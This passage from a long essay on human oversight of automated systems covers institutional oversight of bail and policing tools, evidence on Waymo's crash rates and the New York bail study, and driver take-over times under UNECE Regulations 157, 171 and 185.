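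Overseers of either degree may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A judge may be too tired to question a score, and an auditor may go easy on a developer in the hope of another contract. Laux's response comes from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a democracy because it does not depend on officials being trustworthy: voters can remove them, courts can overrule them and other institutions limit what they may do. He calls this "institutionalised distrust" and proposes six principles for applying it to AI:

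- Justification: an institution gives reasons for using the system and for its choice of overseers, preferably backed by tests of how well they perform.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, so that one dishonest or careless member does less damage.
- Limited competence of institutions: no single body controls all oversight.
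- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a system harms can complain, appeal or go to court.
- Transparency: outsiders can see how the oversight works.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on after two years takes away knowledge that the next one has to acquire, and groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. Laux also thinks the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches requires too few people if its purpose is to improve accuracy, and would add a third. Two people who disagree have no majority, but if three people judge independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time.

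Distrust can even justify removing the human's power to override the system. Laux cites aviation, where Airbus chose "hard" automation, which can overrule a pilot's input to prevent human error, and Boeing chose "soft" automation, which the pilot can overrule. On the institutional view, manufacturers and the authorities that approve their products should choose between these designs based on evidence about when pilots' interventions help. Someone who equates control with the power to intervene would have to prefer Boeing's design whatever the accident figures were.

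### Judges as overseers

Article 26 of the AI Act will require a court that deploys a high-risk tool to assign its oversight to competent, trained people. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) concludes that this task is too big for the judges who use the tool to handle alone, although they are the obvious candidates. The paper assesses the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges would bring to the role, and proposes a different way of involving them that is meant to satisfy the Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

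Overseeing a bail tool can require more than a judge is able to provide. Experience in weighing testimony does not prepare a judge to notice that a model has become less accurate since its developers trained it. A judge's motives can also interfere, because people tend to accept advice that fits what they already believe, a bias known as selective adherence. For example, a judge who thinks that young men are dangerous may follow high risk scores for young men and question low ones. Some bail hearings also last only minutes, which is too short to investigate a model.

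Relying on individual judges can also deprive a court of the consistency it hoped to gain from the tool. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which outlines a doctoral project at the universities of Amsterdam and Tilburg, points out that judges may use their discretion in very different ways. Two similar defendants could then be treated differently because one judge follows the score and another ignores it. The outline adds that a better arrangement is hard to find by trial and error, because a litigant can lose their liberty if an experiment fails. This is a problem for Green's first stage, since courts may have to rely on simulated cases for much of the evidence he asks for.

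*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) proposes dedicated oversight bodies for judicial AI that combine human design with human review. It argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, because they may lack full control over the systems they use. For a bail tool, judges would still decide each case, but such a body could approve the choice of data and the cut-off for "high risk" before any court uses the tool, then examine a year of results.

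### The West Midlands data ethics committee

Police in the West Midlands, the English region around Birmingham, have had a similar body since 2019. The region's police and crime commissioner, the elected official who holds the force to account, set up a data ethics committee to advise on projects from the force's Data Analytics Lab. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) lists its members as community representatives, senior people from the force and the commissioner's office, and volunteers with expertise in subjects such as data science, law and social exclusion. Of the 18 projects the committee reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020, 13 came from the Lab, four from a national police analytics project and one, a facial recognition pilot, from the Home Office.

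The committee can question the police about the projects that come before it. In 2020 it discussed a model for identifying victims of modern slavery. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020), the police could not guarantee that immigration enforcement would never use the output, but did not consider this a reason to give up a tool that might find trafficking victims. When the police were asked to get external legal advice, they said their advice came from the legal service they share with Staffordshire Police. Another time, a member believed that the police updated their reliability grades for intelligence every week. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2022) record the answer that the original grade never changes, so a report that later turns out to be false could keep a high grade. The police did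 not have to change anything in response, but residents can read the answers because most of the papers are public.

The committee's effect is harder to establish. It raised concerns that a model using data about stalking and harassment could produce large numbers of false positives and false negatives, and asked the police to bring the project back after further development. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) show that in July 2020 the Lab dropped a flawed project of its own accord and the committee praised it for doing so. At the same meeting, members discussed a proposal to forecast knife crime over four-week periods. A knife crime model is now one of four machine-learning models that West Midlands Police use for predictions. It rates each square kilometre by the relative likelihood of an offence over the next four weeks, and informs decisions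 about patrols. The model went through ethical review before deployment, but that alone does not show whether the review improved it.

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the committee as purely advisory, with no budget or powers of its own. The chief constable and the commissioner decide whether a project goes ahead. The committee cannot start investigations, and it depends on the police to explain how a tool will affect people. As of 2022, it had not been able to monitor any tool in live use.

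Even police attendance at ethics committee meetings depends on goodwill. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024) record that the chair asked whether a senior police representative would come to future meetings. Less than three months later, the commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024) record that members heard the commissioner saw the committee as a key way of holding the force to account.

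The most detailed assessments of the committee come partly from Oswald, who has chaired it from the start and acknowledges that critics could think her too close to it. She led the 2024 study, which drew on 26 interviews. It concludes that a committee of this kind can make police AI more valid and responsible if it has a clear function, the visible support of the chief constable and commissioner, and genuine community representation, and if operational officers explain how they will use a tool.

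The West Midlands has much of the first stage of Green's proposal but only part of the second. The police describe their projects in writing and outsiders can read most of the documents, but the police don't need public approval before they use a tool. An elected commissioner oversees the process, so voters have some indirect influence. Laux would probably also object that the committee had the same chair for at least five years.

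### Tonight's arrest

A committee that meets every three months cannot help a man whom officers arrest tonight because of a false match. Defenders of institutional control can reply that a police force can guard against such arrests by forbidding officers to arrest anyone on a match alone. That rule would have prevented the Detroit arrest, which rested solely on a match, if the officers had obeyed it. But if officers break the rule, the arrested man needs someone at the police station who will compare his face with the photograph. Neither Green nor Laux would remove that person. Green rejects only relying on human oversight without evidence, and Laux's first-degree overseers work alongside the auditors.

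A majority of the public can also approve an unjust tool. Suppose police patrols hardly affect 80 per cent of a city's residents, while officers repeatedly stop people in the districts where the other 20 per cent live. Most voters might approve the map that sends the officers there. Green's order of stages offers some protection, since the agency must reject a tool that violates fundamental rights before it seeks public approval. However, the agency that wants the tool also writes the justification. Laux's principle of justiciability is a stronger safeguard, because a single resident can take a case to court even if the majority supports the tool.

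In the courts, outside supervision may threaten the independence of judges. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, says that judges must be independent and show the public that they are. If a government agency chose the risk tool, set its cut-off and monitored its use, a defendant could reasonably wonder who had decided on bail. One reply is that independence has never meant freedom from all scrutiny, and Popotas notes that judges already undergo periodic evaluation. Another is that a body can supervise the tool without supervising rulings, especially if judges help to run that body. Every judge remains free to decide if the body withdraws an inaccurate score. Judges may start to follow the score to protect their reputations, however, if the body publishes how often each of them departs from it, yet the body needs much the same data to find out whether overrides improve decisions.

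## The view that results matter more than control

People who think that results matter most see human control as a safety measure, worth having only where it reduces harm or error. If data showed that judges usually make bail decisions worse when they override a score, these people would choose better decisions over the judges' control. Abbink and colleagues, who warn against overrating human control, point out that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their effects, might even see a duty to replace human operators with machines that protect people better.

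### Delegating without losing control

The philosopher Sven Nyholm asks when and why control over automated mobility matters. If control matters only as a means to safety, a passenger in a car without a steering wheel loses nothing unless the car drives worse than they would. If it also matters for its own sake, the passenger loses something even if the car is perfectly safe. But pedestrians never had that control, and mainly need the car to stop for them at crossings.

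In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) observes that people often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that they are losing control to it. He distinguishes controlling something from having control of it, and delegating control from losing it. For example, someone who gets up all night to switch a heater on and off is controlling the heater, but someone with a thermostat has better control of the temperature. Insisting on direct control can even defeat its purpose. A man who drives himself home after four beers keeps control of the wheel but reduces his chance of getting home.

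Di Nucci applies the same idea to politics. According to The Living Library's summary, voters delegate power to representatives in order to be governed better, and may then feel so powerless that they turn to populists.

Di Nucci's argument works best for someone who chooses to delegate. The owner of an automated car picks the destination and can sell the car if it drives badly. Defendants have not delegated anything to a bail tool, and neither have the residents of an area that a policing tool selects for patrol. The state delegates on their behalf, so the argument shows at most that the state can keep control. Defenders of these tools then have to show that the tools treat these people better than officials would.

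### Fifty million driverless miles

Driving provides the strongest evidence for this view. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body that American car insurers fund. It is therefore independent of Waymo's own research, but it relies on the mileage that the company chooses to publish, and Waymo lists the institute's chief research officer among its "safety research partners".

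Crash records for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare. Until June 2025, American rules required operators of driverless cars to report even slight scrapes, whereas people fail to report more than half of all crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biased the comparison against the driverless cars. This left 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver inside.

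For the human benchmark, they divided the number of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years by federal estimates of the miles people drove there. They left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. The comparison covers about 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
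|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Someone hurt | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower, but possibly chance |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Too few to judge |

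The overall result depends on how the three researchers judged minor crashes. They excluded 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor to report. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they were wrong about roughly 139 of these (45 per cent). That seems unlikely, because the records mention police involvement in only 16 per cent of the crashes they excluded across all companies.

The injury figures need more caution. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Nobody died, but human drivers would on average have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than the human benchmark in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its rate was slightly higher than the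 human one, based on just two crashes.

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The company weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The largest gain was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test deaths separately.

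*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven cars. Claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower for Waymo than for human-driven cars in general. Newer cars tend to be safer whoever drives them, but this does not explain much of the difference, because Waymo's claims were still 90 per cent lower than those for recent models with driver assistance.

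This is good evidence against requiring a driver in Waymo's cars on the streets where they now operate. It has little bearing on other companies, most of which publish too little mileage for anyone to calculate a rate. It also does not show that the cars could do without people altogether, because a Waymo car can send remote staff a request for information in unusual situations.

Supporters of driverless cars add that delaying their introduction also harms people. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the American road safety association GHSA, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the number of deaths human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

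### Bail in New York

The best-known evidence from the courts is an older study of bail decisions in New York City, published in 2018 by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. According to Communications of the ACM, it used more than 750,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. The researchers trained a model to predict which defendants would miss court or commit a crime before trial. The model combined many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the model had decided whom to release.

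*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, reports that the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court. The judges had released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge and too strict with low-risk people who faced a serious one.

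The main difficulty is that no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers could not assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because a judge may have jailed them for something not in the records, such as a gang tattoo.

New York assigned cases to judges at random, which partly solves the problem. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 700, and 105 of them miss court. The lenient judge releases 900, and the researchers can observe which of them miss court. From those 900, they can take the 200 whom the model rates as riskiest and count them as jailed. If 72 of the remaining 700 miss court, the model does better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

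This comparison can only show what happens when a lenient judge becomes stricter. The 41.9 per cent figure requires the model to release people whom judges had jailed, so part of it depends on estimates of how those people would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had no similar released group to use for comparison, so they tried several assumptions about how these defendants would have behaved.

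Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 and assumed less about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic errors about risk, and found that a model improved on human decisions where it replaced those errors. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighed crime against jailing.

The New York study was a simulation, so it could not show how judges would respond to a real score. Later field trials tested that. The study still gives a strong reason to doubt that bail decisions are better simply because a judge makes them.

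### When nobody is to blame

A safer system may still leave an injured person with nobody to hold responsible. Some philosophers deny that such responsibility gaps exist. Daniel Tigard argues that technology does not create them, because the practice of holding someone responsible can adapt to new kinds of machines. Nyholm suggests thinking of people as supervisors who work with the machine. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin hold the users of self-driving cars collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance.

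One can also accept that gaps exist but deny that they are serious. At the rates that Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have 100 crashes over a distance in which Waymo's cars had about 32. Even if nobody were to blame for any of the 32, a city that insisted on human drivers in order to have someone to blame would accept about 68 more crashes. It still would not always have someone to blame, because some human drivers crash through no fault of their own.

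This reply is persuasive for ordinary collisions, where compensation covers much of what the victim needs, but insurance only determines who pays. Calling passengers supervisors does not help either if they have no way to supervise the car.

The argument that results matter more than control is weaker for courts and the police, because the state jails people deliberately, whereas a collision is an accident. A man who spends two months in jail because of a false record can reasonably ask who decided to put him there, even if the new system jails fewer people than the old one.

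### When people disagree about success

Judging a system by its results requires an agreed measure of success. Collisions are close to being one, as Laux says of deaths and injuries. But Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel out some or all of their benefit if they increase traffic.

Data on missed court dates are also fairly reliable, because courts record them directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust such outcomes more than arrests, which partly reflect where the police chose to patrol.

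Sentencing has no comparable measure, because judges also consider retribution and deterrence, and no data can show whether a burglar deserved four years. Even when outcomes are measurable, people can disagree about whether they are good. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but slightly more people would have reoffended. The legislature had introduced the tool to reduce imprisonment, so this result would have met its aim, but a victim of one of the additional crimes might consider it a failure.

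People also disagree about fairness, which is another part of success. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 500 would reoffend in the first group and 200 in the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and would reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged but harmless | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

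In both groups, the tool catches 70 per cent of future reoffenders, and 70 per cent of the people it flags would reoffend. Yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Except in rare cases, no tool can satisfy every standard of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to choose between the standards.

Defenders of the results view reply that human decisions share these faults. Judges see the same arrest records and disagree about the purpose of punishment. They may not use the information they say they consider. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best predicted the bail decisions of 75.5 per cent of the participants. Jens Ludwig, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, argues that software makes discrimination easier to prove, provided outsiders can inspect it.

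The reply gives a good reason not to treat human decisions as the standard that software has to match. It does not show that the software is better, since arrests are as poor a measure of a program's success as of an officer's. An analyst can still find out whether people or the software treat similar cases more consistently. But if people disagree about the aims, someone has to choose between them before anyone can count the results, and a defendant may care a great deal whether a judge, a legislator or a software company makes that choice.

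## Can a driver or remote operator take over in time?

A driver or remote operator may not have time to make a decision, whereas a court usually does. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second, so it travels 75 metres before a driver who needs 2.5 seconds can take over, and 300 metres if the driver needs 10 seconds. Santoni de Sio and colleagues point out that the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 define control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. A driver with a steering wheel meets this definition, but how useful that ability is depends on how quickly the driver can exercise it. The same is true for staff who supervise a car from an office.

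### The steps of a take-over

A driver who takes over has to notice a warning or an error, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. The times in this table are invented, but they add up to the 2.5 and 10 seconds above.

| Step | Driver already watching the road | Driver reading a message |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Look | 0 s | 1 s |
| Understand | 1 s | 4 s |
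| Decide | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Act | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 2.5 s | 10 s |
| Distance at 108 km/h | 75 m | 300 m |

Understanding the situation is the slowest step for the second driver, because they have to work out how fast the car is going, who is in the next lane and why the system is disengaging. Their hands may reach the wheel several seconds before they have worked this out, so an experimenter who stops timing when the hands touch the wheel will record a shorter time than the driver needs to drive safely. If the system fails without warning, a driver who is looking elsewhere may never notice that they need to take over.

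Measured take-over times vary widely. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported on 26 drivers in a simulator who either monitored an automated car or read a magazine until it prompted them to take over in non-urgent situations. The fastest take-over took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. A car at 108 km/h would travel 57 metres in the shorter time and 771 metres in the longer. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Earlier experiments had mostly tested urgent situations and found average times of about three seconds. Drivers hurry when they have to, but they may then grab the wheel before they understand what is wrong.

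Eriksson and Stanton criticised the habit of designing these transitions around the average driver. Suppose one car model issues 10,000 transition demands a day, and drivers take three seconds on average but 2 per cent of them need more than ten. If the car simply stopped driving itself after ten seconds, 200 cars a day would have nobody in control. Faster reactions from the other 98 per cent would improve the average without helping any of those 200. Even a good driver may respond slowly when ill, asleep or turned towards a child in the back seat.

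Even a driver who reacts quickly may not take over in time to avoid a sudden hazard. A car travelling at 108 km/h can stop within 90 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but well within its ability. If a stationary lorry first becomes visible at that distance and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, only 15 metres remain. Stopping in 15 metres would require braking six times as hard, about three times what tyres can manage on a dry road.

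### Watching without driving

At level 2 the driver is supposed to be watching already, so the shorter time ought to apply. But George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that these systems require constant attention from drivers while giving them much less to do. People who switch from active control to passive monitoring become less vigilant and react more slowly. They also tend to lose their sense of agency, the feeling that they are causing what the car does, which makes them less ready to accept responsibility for it.

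Steering gives a driver constant feedback on their attention, because a lapse of a second or two moves the car off course and they have to correct it. Someone who only watches doesn't get this feedback, since the road looks the same whether or not they have paid attention for the last ten minutes.

As a system improves, its driver becomes worse at catching its errors. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km and a later version makes one every 100,000 km. A person who drives 15,000 km a year will meet three errors in two years with the first system, and about one in seven years with the second. If the first driver catches 80 per cent of the errors and the second only 20 per cent, the first will miss 0.3 errors a year and the second 0.12. The second car is safer, even though its driver is a much weaker safeguard.

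Crash investigations suggest that inattention matters at least as much as slow reflexes. In April 2024, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's partial automation system, Autopilot, after reviewing 956 crashes and finding patterns in 467. In 211 of these, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible for 109 crashes, and it was at least five seconds in 59 of them. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's measures to keep drivers engaged were too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do.

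The figures do not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous, because they leave out the crashes that drivers prevented and do not compare crashes per mile with those of ordinary cars. But five seconds is twice as long as an attentive driver needs, according to the table above. In those 59 crashes, a driver watching the road would probably have helped more than extra warning time.

### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

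George and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested two ways of dividing the steering between driver and software. Their 24 participants, 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the lane of oncoming traffic. Participants could not use the pedals, so they could prevent a crash only by steering.

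Under shared control, the driver and the software steered at the same time, and the driver felt the software's steering as a force on the wheel. Under traded control, only one of them steered at a time. The software stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force, and gradually resumed once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

Each participant drove once by hand and then eight times with automation, four times in each mode, in random order. Each run lasted about 103 seconds. In every automated run, the software behaved as though it had failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. The motorcyclist's place in the traffic changed from run to run, so participants could not learn where to expect the failure.

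After each run, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10:

- They had sufficient control over the vehicle.
- The vehicle understood their intentions.
- They understood the vehicle's behaviour.
- They and the vehicle were working towards the same goal.
- They felt responsible for the driving.
- They felt safe.
- They trusted the vehicle.

The first five come from the properties Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for designers. George and colleagues then compared the ratings with what the drivers did.

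Drivers reacted sooner under shared control than under traded control, kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist, intervened more often and needed less force. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but its exact size is uncertain because the study measured the driver's response differently in the two modes. It used the moment when driver and software began to push against each other under shared control, and the moment when the driver gained authority over the wheel under traded control. The study also defined an intervention differently in each mode.

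George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the ratings and the drivers' behaviour but confirmed only one: the more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the vehicle understood them. The software followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand and never adapted to the driver. A well-tuned steering wheel can therefore make drivers feel understood by a system that does not track their reasons.

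Also contrary to the prediction, drivers reported more control in runs where they had reacted later. Participants under shared control rated their control higher and also reacted faster, which does not fit overconfidence as a possible explanation. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control. If so, a manufacturer that designed for the feeling of control might end up with drivers who step in later.

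Participants rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers had told them that the software might cause collisions and that they had to intervene, which was apparently enough to make them accept the role. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use drivers' awareness of their responsibility as evidence of control, because people can accept responsibility for something they cannot prevent. Some participants wrote that they felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a move or when their hands were off it.

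Shared control also scored better on control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for running many tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a method of measuring control. The participants were mostly students and academics, nobody could get hurt, and neither steering mode was state of the art (the traded version, for example, had no audible warnings). The study is especially limited as a test of vigilance, because participants knew that the software was unreliable, it failed in every run, and every run lasted less than two minutes. The study can indicate how to design a steering wheel for someone who expects trouble, but a commuter whose car has driven perfectly for a year is in a very different state of mind.

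### Eighteen seconds at level 2

International rules limit how long a driver may look away. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations for much of the world. Its Regulation 171 covers systems that help with both steering and speed. UNECE (2024) explains that these systems do not completely take over the driving task, "thus the responsibility remains with the driver".

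In the version that UNECE first adopted, the car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away at 108 km/h and never looks back, these are the latest moments at which it has to respond:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 s | Intensify the request with sound or vibration | 240 m |
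| 13 s | Instruct the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and speed | 390 m |
| 18 s | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop | 540 m |

The system must first ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds off it, or after ten if the driver is still watching the road. The driver must be able to override the steering at any time with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-litre bottle of water. If the car has to start bringing itself to a stop more than once in a trip because the driver remains disengaged, the manufacturer must lock the system for the rest of that trip. The manufacturer's advertising must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

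The timetable works well when a driver has fallen asleep on an empty road. It protects much less against a sudden error, because a driver may look away for 150 metres without warning and then still has to understand the situation. The regulation also lets manufacturers count drivers as engaged again after their eyes have been back on the road for as little as 200 milliseconds. The car covers six metres in that time, and a camera cannot detect whether the driver has understood anything. However, manufacturers must have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

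Regulation 171 deals with sudden errors mainly by requiring automatic emergency braking and a design that lets the driver correct the system's actions, including its failures, after a realistic reaction time. One way to do this is to limit how sharply the software can steer. A car in the middle of its lane might have 0.9 metres on either side. If a fault can move it sideways at no more than 0.3 metres per second, an attentive driver has at least three seconds before it crosses the line. At one metre per second, the driver has less than one second.

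### Ten seconds at level 3

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but may hand control back to the driver. It has been in force since January 2021, and the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes such a system as in primary control of the vehicle. The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h.

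UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the driver to remain available. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also check for signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If at least two kinds of sign have not confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds, the car must give a warning, followed by a transition demand after 15 more seconds. With the slowest permitted settings, a driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 45 seconds, or 1,350 metres at 108 km/h, before the demand. This delay would be alarming at level 2 but is tolerable at level 3, because the system has to deal with the traffic throughout.

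The system also keeps driving after the demand. It switches off any film or game on the car's own screens and must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, it turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The regulation calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre. The system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting it, unless a severe failure requires an immediate stop.

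Braking at that rate from 108 km/h takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres, on top of the 300 metres the car covers in ten seconds. If the system knows in advance that it cannot continue past a certain point, for example because its route leaves the motorway there, it must be able to stop before that point. A car that keeps its speed until it brakes therefore has to issue the demand more than 410 metres ahead.

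The system cannot give that much notice when a load falls off a lorry. The regulation requires it to tell the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, but also to brake hard or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. The driver can normally override the system by steering or braking, although it may delay switching off until the danger of a collision has passed.

Drivers can also respond too quickly. A driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel could switch off a system that was about to brake, without knowing the reason for braking. Regulation 157 therefore makes the force needed to override the steering depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. If the driver takes hold of the wheel after a takeover demand without steering or braking, the system may hand over control only once it has confirmed that they are attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking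 at the road or the mirrors. The car can confirm that the driver has looked and acted, but it cannot measure whether they have understood the situation.

These timings may change. The Council of the EU lists both regulations among those that the forum could amend in June 2026.

### The worldwide rules of June 2026

At the same session, on 24 June 2026, the forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules do not cover driver assistance. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, there were two votes on identical texts, one for each of two treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, and manufacturers will be able to sell a car approved in one of these countries in the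 others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. According to a notice in the American Federal Register, countries in the second group should then begin to incorporate all or part of the rules into their own law. UNECE expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

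The new rules, which become UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement, depend less on timing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is stricter than the human average that Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with, but harder to test, because no police statistics cover only competent and careful drivers.

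Control here now depends largely on institutions rather than on the driver's power to intervene. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's evidence before anyone rides in the car and continues to receive data afterwards. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating the rules as a "definitive validation" of the technology. American guidance is still voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 31 July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on topics for an update, which it will accept for a year.

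### Help from a distance

A driverless car may still occasionally need a person's help. In remote driving, someone elsewhere steers and brakes over a data link. In remote assistance, they answer a question or suggest a path while the car's software keeps driving and detecting obstacles. Companies may use both, but the two differ greatly in how quickly the person must respond.

A remote driver has all the problems of a driver in the car, plus a delay. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the steering command takes 0.1 seconds to go back, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres during the delay, in addition to the 35 metres it covers during a 2.5-second take-over. A remote driver who was just busy with another car will need longer than 2.5 seconds. To act in an emergency, they would have to watch one car constantly, with the same boredom as a level 2 driver but without the incentive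 to stay alert that comes from being in the car. At walking pace, the car travels only about 40 centimetres during the same delay, so remote driving is a reasonable way to move a car that is stuck. Even then, the car has to be able to stop by itself if the connection fails.

Remote advice avoids most of this because the car can wait for an answer. If the software cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals, for instance, a few extra seconds rarely matter. However, there can be too few staff to answer requests.

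In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 cars. Each sends a request to a remote operator every five hours, and each request takes three minutes to answer. This is enough work for ten operators, and the company has 15 on duty to be safe. Then a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and all 1,000 cars send a request within 15 minutes. The operators can answer five requests a minute, so after those 15 minutes they have answered 75, and 925 cars are still waiting. The last car gets an answer about three hours later.

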